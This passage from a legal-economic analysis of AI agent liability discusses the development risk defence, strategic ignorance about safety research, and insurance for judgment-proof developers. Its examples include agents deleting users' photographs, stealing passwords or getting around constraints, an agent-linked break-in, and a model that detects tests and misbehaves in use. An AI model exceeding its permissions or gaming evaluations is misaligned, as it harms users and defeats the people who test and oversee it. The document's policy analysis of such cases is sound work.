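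None of this defeats the development risk defence, which is a separate argument. A household might show that the agent's deletion of its photographs was an obvious malfunction and still lose because nobody could have discovered the failure mode. But the developer would have to prove this with evidence about the whole field's knowledge, and uncertainty about that knowledge would count against the developer.

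Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that exclude the defence, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest. A state that proposes one must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A legislature that wanted to encourage propensity research could use this procedure to remove the defence for AI agents alone.

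### American state-of-the-art rules

American courts have debated the same issue under the name "state of the art". In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. The companies replied that nobody could have known about the danger at the time. New Jersey's highest court rejected this defence. It reasoned that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that making companies pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to spend more. It also doubted that juries could work out what scientists might have known decades earlier.

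Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court limited *Beshada* to its circumstances. A woman had sued over an antibiotic that discoloured her teeth when she took it as a child. The court held that a drug company must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available or obtainable. But the company had to prove that the information was unavailable, since it was in the best position to know.

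The Third Restatement on products liability, from 1998, is closer to *Feldman*. Its opening section makes sellers liable for defective products (quoted in Polinsky and Shavell 2010). Later sections define defects in design and warnings in terms of foreseeable risks. A comment adds that a seller must test its product reasonably before sale, and that courts will assume the seller knows whatever such testing would have revealed. This rule resembles the second version of negligence in the table above, which produces the right amount of research if courts apply it accurately.

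| Rule | Knowledge that counts | Who has to prove what was knowable |
|---|---|---|
| *Beshada* (1982) | Everything known at trial | Nobody |
| *Feldman* (1984) | What an expert could reasonably have obtained by the time of sale | Manufacturer |
| Third Restatement (1998) | What reasonable testing would have revealed | Usually the plaintiff |
| EU directive of 1985 | The most advanced accessible knowledge at release | Manufacturer |
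| EU directive of 2024 | The same, extended to the period of the manufacturer's control | Manufacturer |

The burden of proof matters a great deal when care is hidden. Under the Restatement, a household usually has to show what reasonable testing would have revealed. The household would need an expert to reconstruct tests that the developer never ran, on a model the expert may not be able to use. Under *Feldman* or the European directives, the developer loses if neither side can prove what was knowable.

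The reasoning in *Beshada* is especially strong for AI. Thousands of companies, universities and hospitals contribute to the state of the art in aviation or medicine, but only a few companies have full access to the most capable AI models. Their research therefore largely determines what anyone can know about how those models fail. If they all neglect the same question, each can truthfully say that nobody knew the answer. The European defence protects a company from liability in that situation, although it doesn't excuse a company for knowing less than others do.

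### Whether anyone could have discovered an agent's failure

A court would have to decide how specifically to describe a defect before it could decide whether the defect was discoverable. If an agent deleted a family's wedding photographs while sorting tax receipts, nobody would have predicted that exact failure, but people have known for some time that agents can delete data without permission.

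Shavell raises this problem in his 2005 survey when discussing freak accidents, such as a dog that drinks nitroglycerin at a mining site and explodes. He argues that excusing companies for such accidents gives them less reason to learn about their risks, although some lawyers think the excuse does no harm because nobody could have foreseen the accident. He adds that courts may struggle to separate foreseeable accidents from unforeseeable ones, and almost any accident looks extraordinarily unlikely when described in enough detail.

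In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not identify the infected bags. The English judge held that the defence did not apply, because the risk was known. A Dutch court had allowed the defence in 1999, in a case about blood infected with HIV.

If courts follow the English approach, general research on misbehaviour could defeat the defence for many agents. A household's lawyer could point to system cards and to the METR survey in which developers reported that their models had got around constraints. The developer would answer that reports about other models do not reveal a defect in this one. New drugs are known to sometimes have unexpected side effects, and if that were enough to defeat the defence, no drug company could ever use it. The comparison with blood is also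 imperfect, because the hepatitis virus was only in some bags, while every copy of a model has the same failure mode.

A sensible test would be whether the published work was specific enough to tell a competent tester what to look for. A general warning that agents may pursue their goals in harmful ways gives the tester little help. If a paper reports that agents delete files when they run out of disk space, the tester can fill a disk and watch what happens. Under this test, each published finding would reduce the range of failures that developers could call undiscoverable. Publication might also help rival companies, which gives a developer a separate reason to keep a finding private. An unpublished finding would probably not count against a rival, since accessible knowledge does not include another company's private files.

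Even a tester who knows what to look for may need a great many runs to see a rare failure. Suppose the agent deletes photographs in one of every 100,000 jobs. A tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $5 a run, that would cost $1.5 million, and a court could reasonably call the failure discoverable. If the behaviour appeared only in three-day jobs that cost $2,000 each, the same number of runs would cost $600 million. American courts would probably excuse a developer that did not spend that much, because they ask what reasonable testing would reveal. The European directives contain no explicit limit on cost, though a judge might find one in the requirement that the knowledge be accessible.

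### Updates and continuing control

The standard economic model of product liability is of little use for analysing updates, because it assumes that a firm receives no private information between the sale and the harm (*Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, 2015). That assumption is reasonable for a product like a toaster, but a developer that runs an agent on its own servers can learn something from every job if it looks at the logs.

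The 2024 directive takes this into account by defining control broadly. A product remains under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a hosted agent usually means its entire working life. Suppose a developer releases the photograph agent in January 2027, researchers publish a paper describing the failure mode in April, and a family loses its photographs in July. Under the 1985 directive, the developer could base its defence on what was known in January, but under the 2024 directive, the April paper should defeat that defence. Article 11(2) also stops a manufacturer from arguing that the product was safe at release if the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

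American law places weaker duties on sellers after a sale. The Restatement requires a warning if a reasonable seller would give one, but generally does not require a recall unless the government orders one or the seller undertakes one. A developer that keeps supplying its agent as a service might still face an ordinary negligence claim for failing to repair a known fault.

Extending the relevant period gives a developer a strong reason to follow the literature, monitor its agents and repair them, but less reason to do original research. Suppose the $50 million of harm would occur evenly over two years, and outside researchers are sure to publish the failure mode after six months. The developer could wait for them and then make the $4 million change, at an expected cost of $800,000, instead of paying $2.8 million for its own research and any fix. During those six months, the households would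 suffer an expected loss of $2.5 million, for which the defence would excuse the developer. Society's total cost would be $3.3 million with waiting and $2.8 million with research. Without the defence, the developer would be liable for the households' loss as well, so it would pay for the research.

Monitoring could make a defect discoverable sooner, because once the first deletions appear in the developer's logs, a claimant can argue that anyone with access to the logs could have found the defect by ordinary methods. Private logs may not count as part of the objective state of knowledge, but a court is unlikely to let a company call a defect undiscoverable when its own records showed it. The directive also gives no grace period for repairs, so if researchers published their findings on Friday and the agent deleted photographs on Saturday, the defence might fail even though no developer could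 have retrained the model in time.

### Insurance and innovation

Supporters of the defence argue that insurers cannot price a danger that nobody has identified. An insurer that puts the chance of a $50 million loss at 5% will expect to pay $2.5 million, while one that puts it at 40% will expect to pay $20 million. A developer that cannot find affordable cover may delay its product or sell it elsewhere. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, concluded in a 2004 study for the European Commission that the defence helped to protect innovation, and recommended keeping it.

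The argument for the defence is strongest when no research could have found the problem, because liability then cannot lead to better research and may keep a useful product off the market. Suppose an agent has an undiscoverable failure mode with an expected harm of $10 million. The developer would earn $8 million before damages, and other people would gain $15 million beyond what they pay. Releasing the agent would make society $13 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would not release it. If those other people gained only $1 million, the release would make society $1 million worse off, but a developer protected by the defence would still release the agent.

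The risk is uncertain with or without the defence. If the developer is excused, the households bear the same unknown loss, and they know much less about the agent. Shavell also shows that when damages exclude unlikely harms, a company takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity, because its expected payments fall below the harm it causes. And a court cannot limit the defence to dangers that were truly undiscoverable without making the difficult judgments described above. However, European courts have rarely accepted the defence, so abolishing it might have only a small effect on research or innovation.

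Insurance can discourage research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is. Suppose the research were free but the change to the training would cost $45 million. A developer that skipped the research could buy full insurance for $10 million, its expected loss. If it did the research, it would have an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying $45 million, for an average of $9 million. A small company might choose the certain $10 million, even though research is cheaper on average.

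Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes this fear. With the original figures, the insurer would charge every developer that did the research $800,000 and refund the $4 million cost of retraining to the one in five that found the failure mode. Each developer would pay a total of $2.8 million, including the research, whatever it found. The policy depends on Bajtelsmit and Thistle's assumption that insurers can verify precautions, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do.

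German drug law suggests that insurers will cover unknown dangers if the law caps total liability. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, Germany made drug companies liable from 1978 for harmful medicines even if nobody could have discovered the danger. The law requires companies to arrange cover and caps their liability, currently at €120 million when one medicine harms several people. A cap need not remove the incentive for research. In the photograph example, a developer with no development risk defence would still find research worthwhile if the cap was above $14 million. A 20% chance of paying $14 million has an expected cost of $2.8 million, which is also the cost of the research and any fix.

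## When safety research becomes evidence against the company

In the photograph example, research cost the developer only money. Research also produces records, which victims' lawyers can usually demand to see in an American lawsuit. Suppose the developer's researchers report in March that the agent deletes photographs on long jobs, and the company takes until July to retrain it. A family that lost its photographs in May can use the report as evidence that the agent deleted them and that the company knew about the problem but kept selling the agent. Without the study, the family would have a weaker case. Choosing not to find something out because the answer could be costly is called strategic ignorance.

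The same file can help the company. As Ramakrishnan notes, a developer that investigates its risks can offer that work as proof of reasonable care. How much the file helps or hurts depends on the liability rule.

| What the file may show | Effect under negligence | Effect under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent caused the harm | Victim must prove this | Victim must prove this, and little else |
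| The developer took too little care | Victim must prove this too | Irrelevant to compensation |
| The developer knew the danger and carried on | Can lead to punitive damages | Can lead to punitive damages |
| The developer investigated and responded | Can defeat the claim | Helps only against punitive damages |

Strict liability therefore doesn't make the file harmless, and evidence of bad conduct can raise awards for suffering under either rule.

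### The lesson from untested chemicals

Legal scholars have studied this problem for toxic chemicals. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) wrote that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and that liability law was partly responsible. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that it can cause such an illness. If the manufacturer hasn't done the research, probably nobody has. By 1987 the US government had tested only 308 substances in animals to see whether they cause cancer. Wagner calls the manufacturer's resulting protection from liability "immunity for ignorance".

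A manufacturer that does test faces what she calls a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a company for dangers that state-of-the-art research could not have revealed, but plaintiffs can often sue in a state without that defence. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short of the state of the art. The company then loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use any adverse results against it.

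Margaret Berger, an evidence law scholar, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a company may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are against its interests. Berger argued that victims shouldn't have to prove that a substance can cause their type of illness, and that liability should instead be based on the company's failure to develop and share information about the risk.

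The 80% figure does not show how much of the ignorance is due to liability law. Wagner also blames weak market pressure and weak regulation, and she found no earlier study of how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies go beyond staying ignorant and invest in discrediting public research that suggests they are doing harm.

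Her argument is weaker for injuries that appear at once, because victims can usually trace those without the manufacturer's help. The theft of a password, for example, may show up in server logs within hours. But the effect of months of chatbot conversations on a troubled teenager is much closer to the chemical cases.

### Which rule discourages research more

Ramakrishnan concludes that each rule is worse for the company in one respect. Under strict liability, evidence of causation hurts the company more, because a victim who proves causation doesn't also have to prove fault. Under negligence, the company's findings can also help prove fault.

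An example with invented figures can test this. Suppose a flaw in an agent caused $10 million of losses to outsiders last year and will cause another $10 million next year unless it is fixed. A study would reveal the flaw in time for the developer to prevent next year's losses at almost no cost, but last year's victims could use the study in court. If the harm is easy to trace, they have a 90% chance of proving that the agent caused it, with or without the study. If it is hard to trace, the study raises that chance from 20% to 60%. Under negligence, they must also prove that the developer was at fault. The study raises their chance of proving this from 25% to 60%, because it shows that a modest test would have exposed the flaw.

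| Type of harm and rule | Expected damages over both years, without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to trace, strict liability | $18.0m | $9.0m |
| Easy to trace, negligence | $4.5m | $5.4m |
| Hard to trace, strict liability | $4.0m | $6.0m |
| Hard to trace, negligence | $1.0m | $3.6m |

The study prevents $10 million of harm, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. But a developer gains from it only under strict liability, and only when the harm is easy to trace. In the other three cases the developer is better off not knowing, even if the study is free.

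Ramakrishnan suspects that replacing negligence with strict liability would discourage safety research even more. That is right if the study helps to prove only causation, because it would then raise the company's bill for hard-to-trace harm by $2 million under strict liability and by only $500,000 under negligence. If the study also helps to prove fault, negligence discourages it more, raising the bill by $2.6 million compared with $2 million under strict liability. For harm that is easy to trace, strict liability clearly discourages the study less on these figures.

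Shavell finds that strict liability leads a company to do the right amount of research. Wagner objects that Shavell wrongly assumes victims can get the evidence they need from someone other than the company.

Harm already done discourages safety research because the victims could use a study as evidence. A developer that finds and fixes a fault before release has no earlier victims, so strategic ignorance threatens monitoring and research on agents already in use more than it threatens testing before release. Punitive damages add to the threat. A study finished this year doesn't prove that the company knew of the danger last year, but it may quote old complaints that managers ignored. If that evidence doubled last year's damages, even the strictly liable developer in the top row would pay $18 million with or without the study, and would have no reason to do it.

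A company can also avoid creating evidence through the way it releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. If a criminal uses a copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, whereas a developer that hosts the model can log its use. Suppose hosting leads to $10 million of harm, which victims can trace to the model 80% of the time, and publishing the weights leads to $20 million, which they can trace 20% of the time. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $8 million if it hosts and $4 million if it publishes, so it has a reason to choose the more dangerous release.

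Ramakrishnan points out that negligence can counter the incentive to choose the riskier release, because a court may find that release careless. With these figures, it does so only if victims who trace the harm are more than twice as likely to prove fault after publication as after hosting.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The suit by Adam Raine's family shows how a company's testing can become evidence for both sides. The family alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and OpenAI replies that the testing was thorough. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company cites "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and a public safety scorecard for the model, GPT-4o. This defense gives the plaintiffs a strong reason to ask for the records behind the scorecard, and those records might support either account.

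A related complaint concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The executor of the mother's estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that the testing had been cut short. Nobody has proved this, but it shows why a company might worry about the minutes of its safety meetings, since a board that never discussed the testing would have left no record of it.

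OpenAI also disputes causation in *Raine*, alleging that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. Research into how long conversations affect suicidal users would be relevant to causation under both negligence and strict liability. In a Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Internal studies of how the model responds to people planning violence could make such a defence harder to maintain.

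A San Francisco court is now handling *Raine* together with 11 other cases (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software based service" and not a product. If the court agrees, the families could lose their product liability claims and would depend more on proving negligence, which would make the testing records more important. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the son's estate to pursue a second suit over the murder and suicide (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He ruled only that the suit could run alongside the state case, and did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

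### Internal research in the social media trials

Juries have already seen this kind of evidence in cases against social media companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. It found that both companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

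Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury relied heavily on internal documents and research. Meta had surveyed more than 50,000 people in ten countries about how they compared their appearance with others'. A 2019 internal presentation about Instagram stated, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A careful company would do this sort of research, and it became some of the best-known evidence against Meta.

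The jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. Hindustan Times connects this to most of the internal evidence being about Meta, which would mean that the company with more internal documents in evidence paid more. But those documents also included plans to attract children, and the jurors may have thought that Instagram did more of the damage. One juror said that the jury wanted the companies "to feel it", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That suggests the jurors were angry about what the companies did with their knowledge, not about the research that produced it, though a company lawyer could still conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

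The award was tiny for companies of this size, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)). A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay much more, $375 million, the day before the Los Angeles verdict. In another trial that began in August, the company could owe as much as $1 trillion, according to Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026).

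Meta may have become more guarded about its research well before these trials. Much of that research became public in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave documents to the Wall Street Journal. In 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects within weeks of the leak. They said it had also suggested involving lawyers in such projects so that legal privilege would protect the communications. Meta disputed their account and said it had continued to approve research on young people's safety. If the employees are right, Meta changed how it recorded and controlled research after the leak but did not necessarily stop it.

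### Why AI developers still publish damaging findings

AI developers have published a lot that plaintiffs can use. OpenAI's own reports, for example, show that it missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, and California drew part of its complaint from them. Publishing them looks like a mistake if OpenAI's interests are viewed narrowly.

A developer might disclose damaging findings for several reasons. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so staying silent might have looked like concealment once the connection became public. Some safety researchers might leave or become whistleblowers if their employer hid serious findings. A developer may also want to show that its rivals have the same problem, as OpenAI argued when California sued.

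Another reason is legal. Ramakrishnan says that regulators push makers of cars and chemicals to test and disclose, and that AI has no comparable regime. This is now slightly overstated, given California's law on reporting serious incidents. He also warns against assuming that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. Outsiders can count the damaging findings that developers publish but not the studies they decided against running.

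### Protecting research from lawsuits

Legislators could keep some research out of court. A few American courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which protects an organisation's candid review of its own failures. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to give a plaintiff the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. Other courts have rejected or limited the privilege, so a developer could not rely on it without a statute.

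With a full privilege, last year's victims in the table above would have the same evidence as before the study, and the developer would still prevent next year's harm. The study would therefore halve the developer's bill in every row. It would save the developer $9 million for easily traced harm under strict liability, but only $500,000 for hard-to-trace harm under negligence, where the privilege would remove the penalty for research without creating much of a reward.

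A privilege that keeps safety research out of court harms victims only if the company would have done the research without it. If fear of lawsuits would otherwise have stopped the study, victims would have had no study to use. But Meta studied teenagers without such a privilege, so protecting that research would have weakened the young woman's case and might not have benefited society. A better privilege would cover only companies that promptly reported a danger and acted on it. It would also have to stop a developer from showing the jury its favourable tests while withholding the rest.

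Protected reporting is a narrower option with a smaller downside. Since 1976, NASA has run a system for American pilots and other aviation staff to report safety problems in confidence. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people. A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as a case where an agent found a password but did not use it. Near misses harm nobody, so keeping these reports confidential would deprive few victims of evidence. But the system would not help with the hardest problem, which is research into harm the agent has already done.

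A legislature could also limit punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks abolishing them would do too much harm, since compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to take care. A narrower limit could protect developers that disclosed a danger quickly and began to fix it, while keeping punitive damages for concealment. In the Los Angeles case, that would have shifted attention from the Meta researchers' findings to how managers responded. Such a limit would not make evidence of causation any less costly to the company.

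### Making ignorance expensive

Wagner proposed the opposite approach, penalizing companies that do not test. A victim would have to show that the manufacturer had not done minimum testing, that she had been exposed to the product in a normal or foreseeable way, and that the product could plausibly have caused her serious harm. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If the manufacturer had completed the minimum tests, the ordinary rules would apply. If it had published comprehensive tests showing a low risk, it would be immune from suit even if later research proved the product harmful.

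Courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California hotel had no lifeguard, although an inspector had notified it of the violation three times. A father and son drowned in the pool, and the court found for the family even though nobody could say how the drownings happened.

Suppose such a presumption raised the victims' chance of establishing causation against an untested agent from 20% to 80% in the hard-to-trace case, and that doing the study removed the presumption. A strictly liable developer would then expect to pay $16 million without the study and $6 million with it. Under negligence, a developer would expect to pay $4 million without the study and $3.6 million with it. Both developers would now gain from the research, though the one under negligence would not do the study if it cost more than $400,000.

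Allen and Nafisi (2010), in *Daubert and Its Discontents*, object to proposals that remove the need to prove causation. They think such rules may "redistribute winners and losers" without serving the law's aims, and often hurt the people they are meant to help. This objection is strong if humans commit most password thefts, because an untested developer would then pay for many crimes its agent had nothing to do with. It applies more to Berger's proposal than to Wagner's, which lets the company rebut the presumption. Courts could reduce the problem further by requiring evidence, such as a server log, that the agent had been in contact with the victim's system.

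Defining the minimum would be harder for agents than for chemicals. Wagner suggested one or two short laboratory studies as a temporary standard, and chemicals had a cheap screening test that rarely raised a false alarm. No equivalent exists for an agent's tendency to steal passwords, so a developer might run a shallow test just to avoid the presumption. Wagner's rule also would not require follow-up research after bad first results, a weakness she accepted because she thought companies needed a clear rule. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she goes further and argues that liability should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. That brings back the problem of hidden care, because someone would have to judge whether the investigation was rigorous. Her proposed immunity for thorough testing would be especially risky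 for AI, since a model that detects a test can pass it and still misbehave in use.

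## Harm the developer never pays for

Wagner's immunity would deliberately exempt a company from damages if its agent had been thoroughly tested. A developer can also avoid paying because it runs out of money, nobody connects the harm to its agent, or the law does not compensate the loss. Strict liability rewards hidden care only by reducing the damages a developer expects to pay, so the reward shrinks when the developer would not have to pay for some of the harm.

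### A developer worth less than the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. The utility can lose only what it owns, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

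In the standard model, a strictly liable company minimizes x + p(x)h, its spending on care plus the expected harm. A company with assets of only y minimizes x + p(x) × min(y, h) instead, so it ignores any harm above y.

Suppose the developer in the base example has $30 million in assets. An accident still does $100 million of harm, but the developer can lose at most $30 million.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Bill under strict liability | Bill under negligence | Society's total |
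|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $3.0m | $3.0m | $10m |
| Hidden depth only | $1m | 7% | $3.1m | $3.1m | $8m |
| Documented testing only | $2m | 6% | $3.8m | $2.0m | $8m |
| Both | $3m | 3% | $3.9m | $3.0m | $6m |

Under strict liability, the developer now takes no precautions, because each costs more than it saves. Under negligence, it pays $2 million for documented testing and avoids all liability. Negligence is therefore the better rule for this developer, by $2 million a year. Shavell explains that due care ends liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. Neither rule leads this developer to pay for hidden depth.

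The ranking depends on how much the developer owns.

| Developer's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence | Better rule for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20m | Nothing | Nothing | Equal |
| $20m to $33m | Nothing | Documented testing | Negligence |
| $33m to $50m | Hidden depth | Documented testing | Equal |
| Above $50m | Both | Documented testing | Strict liability |

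So in this example, strict liability needs a developer that can pay just over half of the harm, not all of it.

The advantage of negligence also depends on which accidents a careless developer has to pay for. In the tables, a developer without documented testing pays for every accident. If it pays only for accidents that the testing would have prevented, a developer with $30 million in assets expects to pay $1.2 million in damages, which is less than the testing costs. It then skips the testing under negligence as well as under strict liability, and strict liability is at least as good as negligence at every level of assets.

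Spending on care also reduces the money that victims could collect after an accident. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, concludes that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when this happens. In the example, the $1 million for deeper testing effectively costs the developer $930,000, because it had a 7% chance of losing that money in an accident anyway. The testing saves the developer $900,000, so it still falls slightly short of being worth the cost. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely.

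### Disasters too large for any developer

The largest developers can easily pay for a stolen customer list, but a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion in damage and the other $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care.

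In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm if it takes no precautions. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Bill under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.40bn |

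Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. With the basic regime, the developer expects to pay at most $50 million in damages, so it would spend up to that much more on precautions to escape liability. The advanced regime costs an extra $40 million and the comprehensive one an extra $190 million. If courts required the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, being negligent would be cheaper for the developer.

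Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practices for testing offers some protection against bankruptcy. This is a good argument for practices that a court would recognise, but it gives the lawyers no reason to ask for inventive testing that a court would never notice.

Character.AI's owner, a chatbot company with lawsuits pending, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing and staff costs, so the case doesn't show that lawsuits alone can bankrupt an AI company.

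Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for victims. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, which would leave plaintiffs to share the proceeds with other creditors. On 2 December, CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that Disney would pay another $20 million for a technology licence. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and the next day state attorneys general asked to postpone the hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

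### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters by adding punitive damages to awards for smaller, related harms that they can pay for.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $100 million of expected harm a year, most of which the developer would never pay. If a court added $1 billion to the award for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million a year, which would give it a reason to take precautions, even hidden ones, against both events.

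But the developer could also save money by preventing only the small accidents. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. Research into why an agent ignores instructions might reduce both, while a filter for one type of password probably would not. A court would have to judge how much the precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk, and estimate the chance of something that had never happened.

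The remedy works only if small accidents come before large ones and the developer can pay the larger award. Weil concedes that it would not work well if executives expected few such early accidents. A company with only $30 million loses the same amount whether the award is $30 million or $1 billion.

Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

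### Whether an insurer can see hidden care

Insurance could make a small developer pay for large risks in advance, but the developer is unlikely to buy it voluntarily. Without insurance, the $30 million developer expects to lose $3 million a year. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $10 million if it took no precautions. According to Shavell, insurance is unattractive in such cases because much of the premium would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims.

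Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would deal with this reluctance. It would apply to training as well as deployment and require more cover for more dangerous capabilities. Shavell's 2005 article shows that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken the incentive for care if they cannot, so in the example the effect on care depends on what the insurer can check.

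| What the insurer can check | Developer's choice | Cost of care plus premium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither precaution | $10m |
| Documented testing | Documented testing | $8m |
| Documented testing and its depth | Both | $6m |

An insurer that can check only the precautions a jury can check will produce the same care as simple negligence. The insurer could make the developer bear part of each loss, but deeper testing would be worthwhile for the developer only if that part exceeded $33 million, and this developer has only $30 million.

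Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would keep the developer's money at risk, but it would also exclude some small companies whose products are worth having. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties may be the best policy if care affects the size of the harm instead of its probability. Care affects the size of the harm in Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example, where the developer gains nothing by making the disaster smaller.

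An insurer has some advantages over a jury. It can ask questions before anything goes wrong, refuse cover to a company that won't answer, and compare several developers. It also doesn't have to prove that testing was inadequate. Suppose it charges $3 million to developers it thinks test deeply and $6 million to the others. It has to be right only slightly more than two thirds of the time for a developer to gain by spending $1 million on deeper testing.

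Cyber insurers mostly did not learn to make such judgments. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers of AI catastrophes would do better, as nuclear insurers have. He proposes making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would require insurance and cap total liability well above what developers could be expected to pay themselves. Trout thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without producing more care.

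American nuclear insurers pool their capacity and send specialized engineers to inspect plants. Trout argues that pooling removes a common obstacle to safety work, which is that competing insurers have little reason to pay for research their rivals can use. The nuclear industry's own safety institute also inspects plants. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the board and the regulator that the company had ignored its warnings.

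Shavell's 1986 article, by contrast, uses the example of a nuclear utility to argue that insurance reduces the utility's reason to train its operators if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. Inspections can reveal some of this hidden care at nuclear plants, where inspectors can draw on long operating experience and detailed engineering standards. An insurer of AI agents would have much less to go on, though it could require developers to admit embedded evaluators as a condition of cover. Trout also attributes the nuclear industry's self-regulation partly to the constant threat of government action, so the nuclear precedent is weaker evidence that insurance would work without a strong regulator.

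Pooling money can also give competitors a reason to care about each other's testing. Suppose ten developers, each with $30 million, agree to cover whatever the responsible developer cannot pay. After a $100 million accident, the other nine pay about $7.8 million each. The responsible developer still loses only $30 million, so its incentive does not change. But if it tested more deeply, the other nine would together save $2.1 million a year, more than the testing costs, so they would benefit from insisting on it. They also employ people who can recognise good testing, though the developer might still refuse to show its methods to rivals.

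### What the missing test would have found

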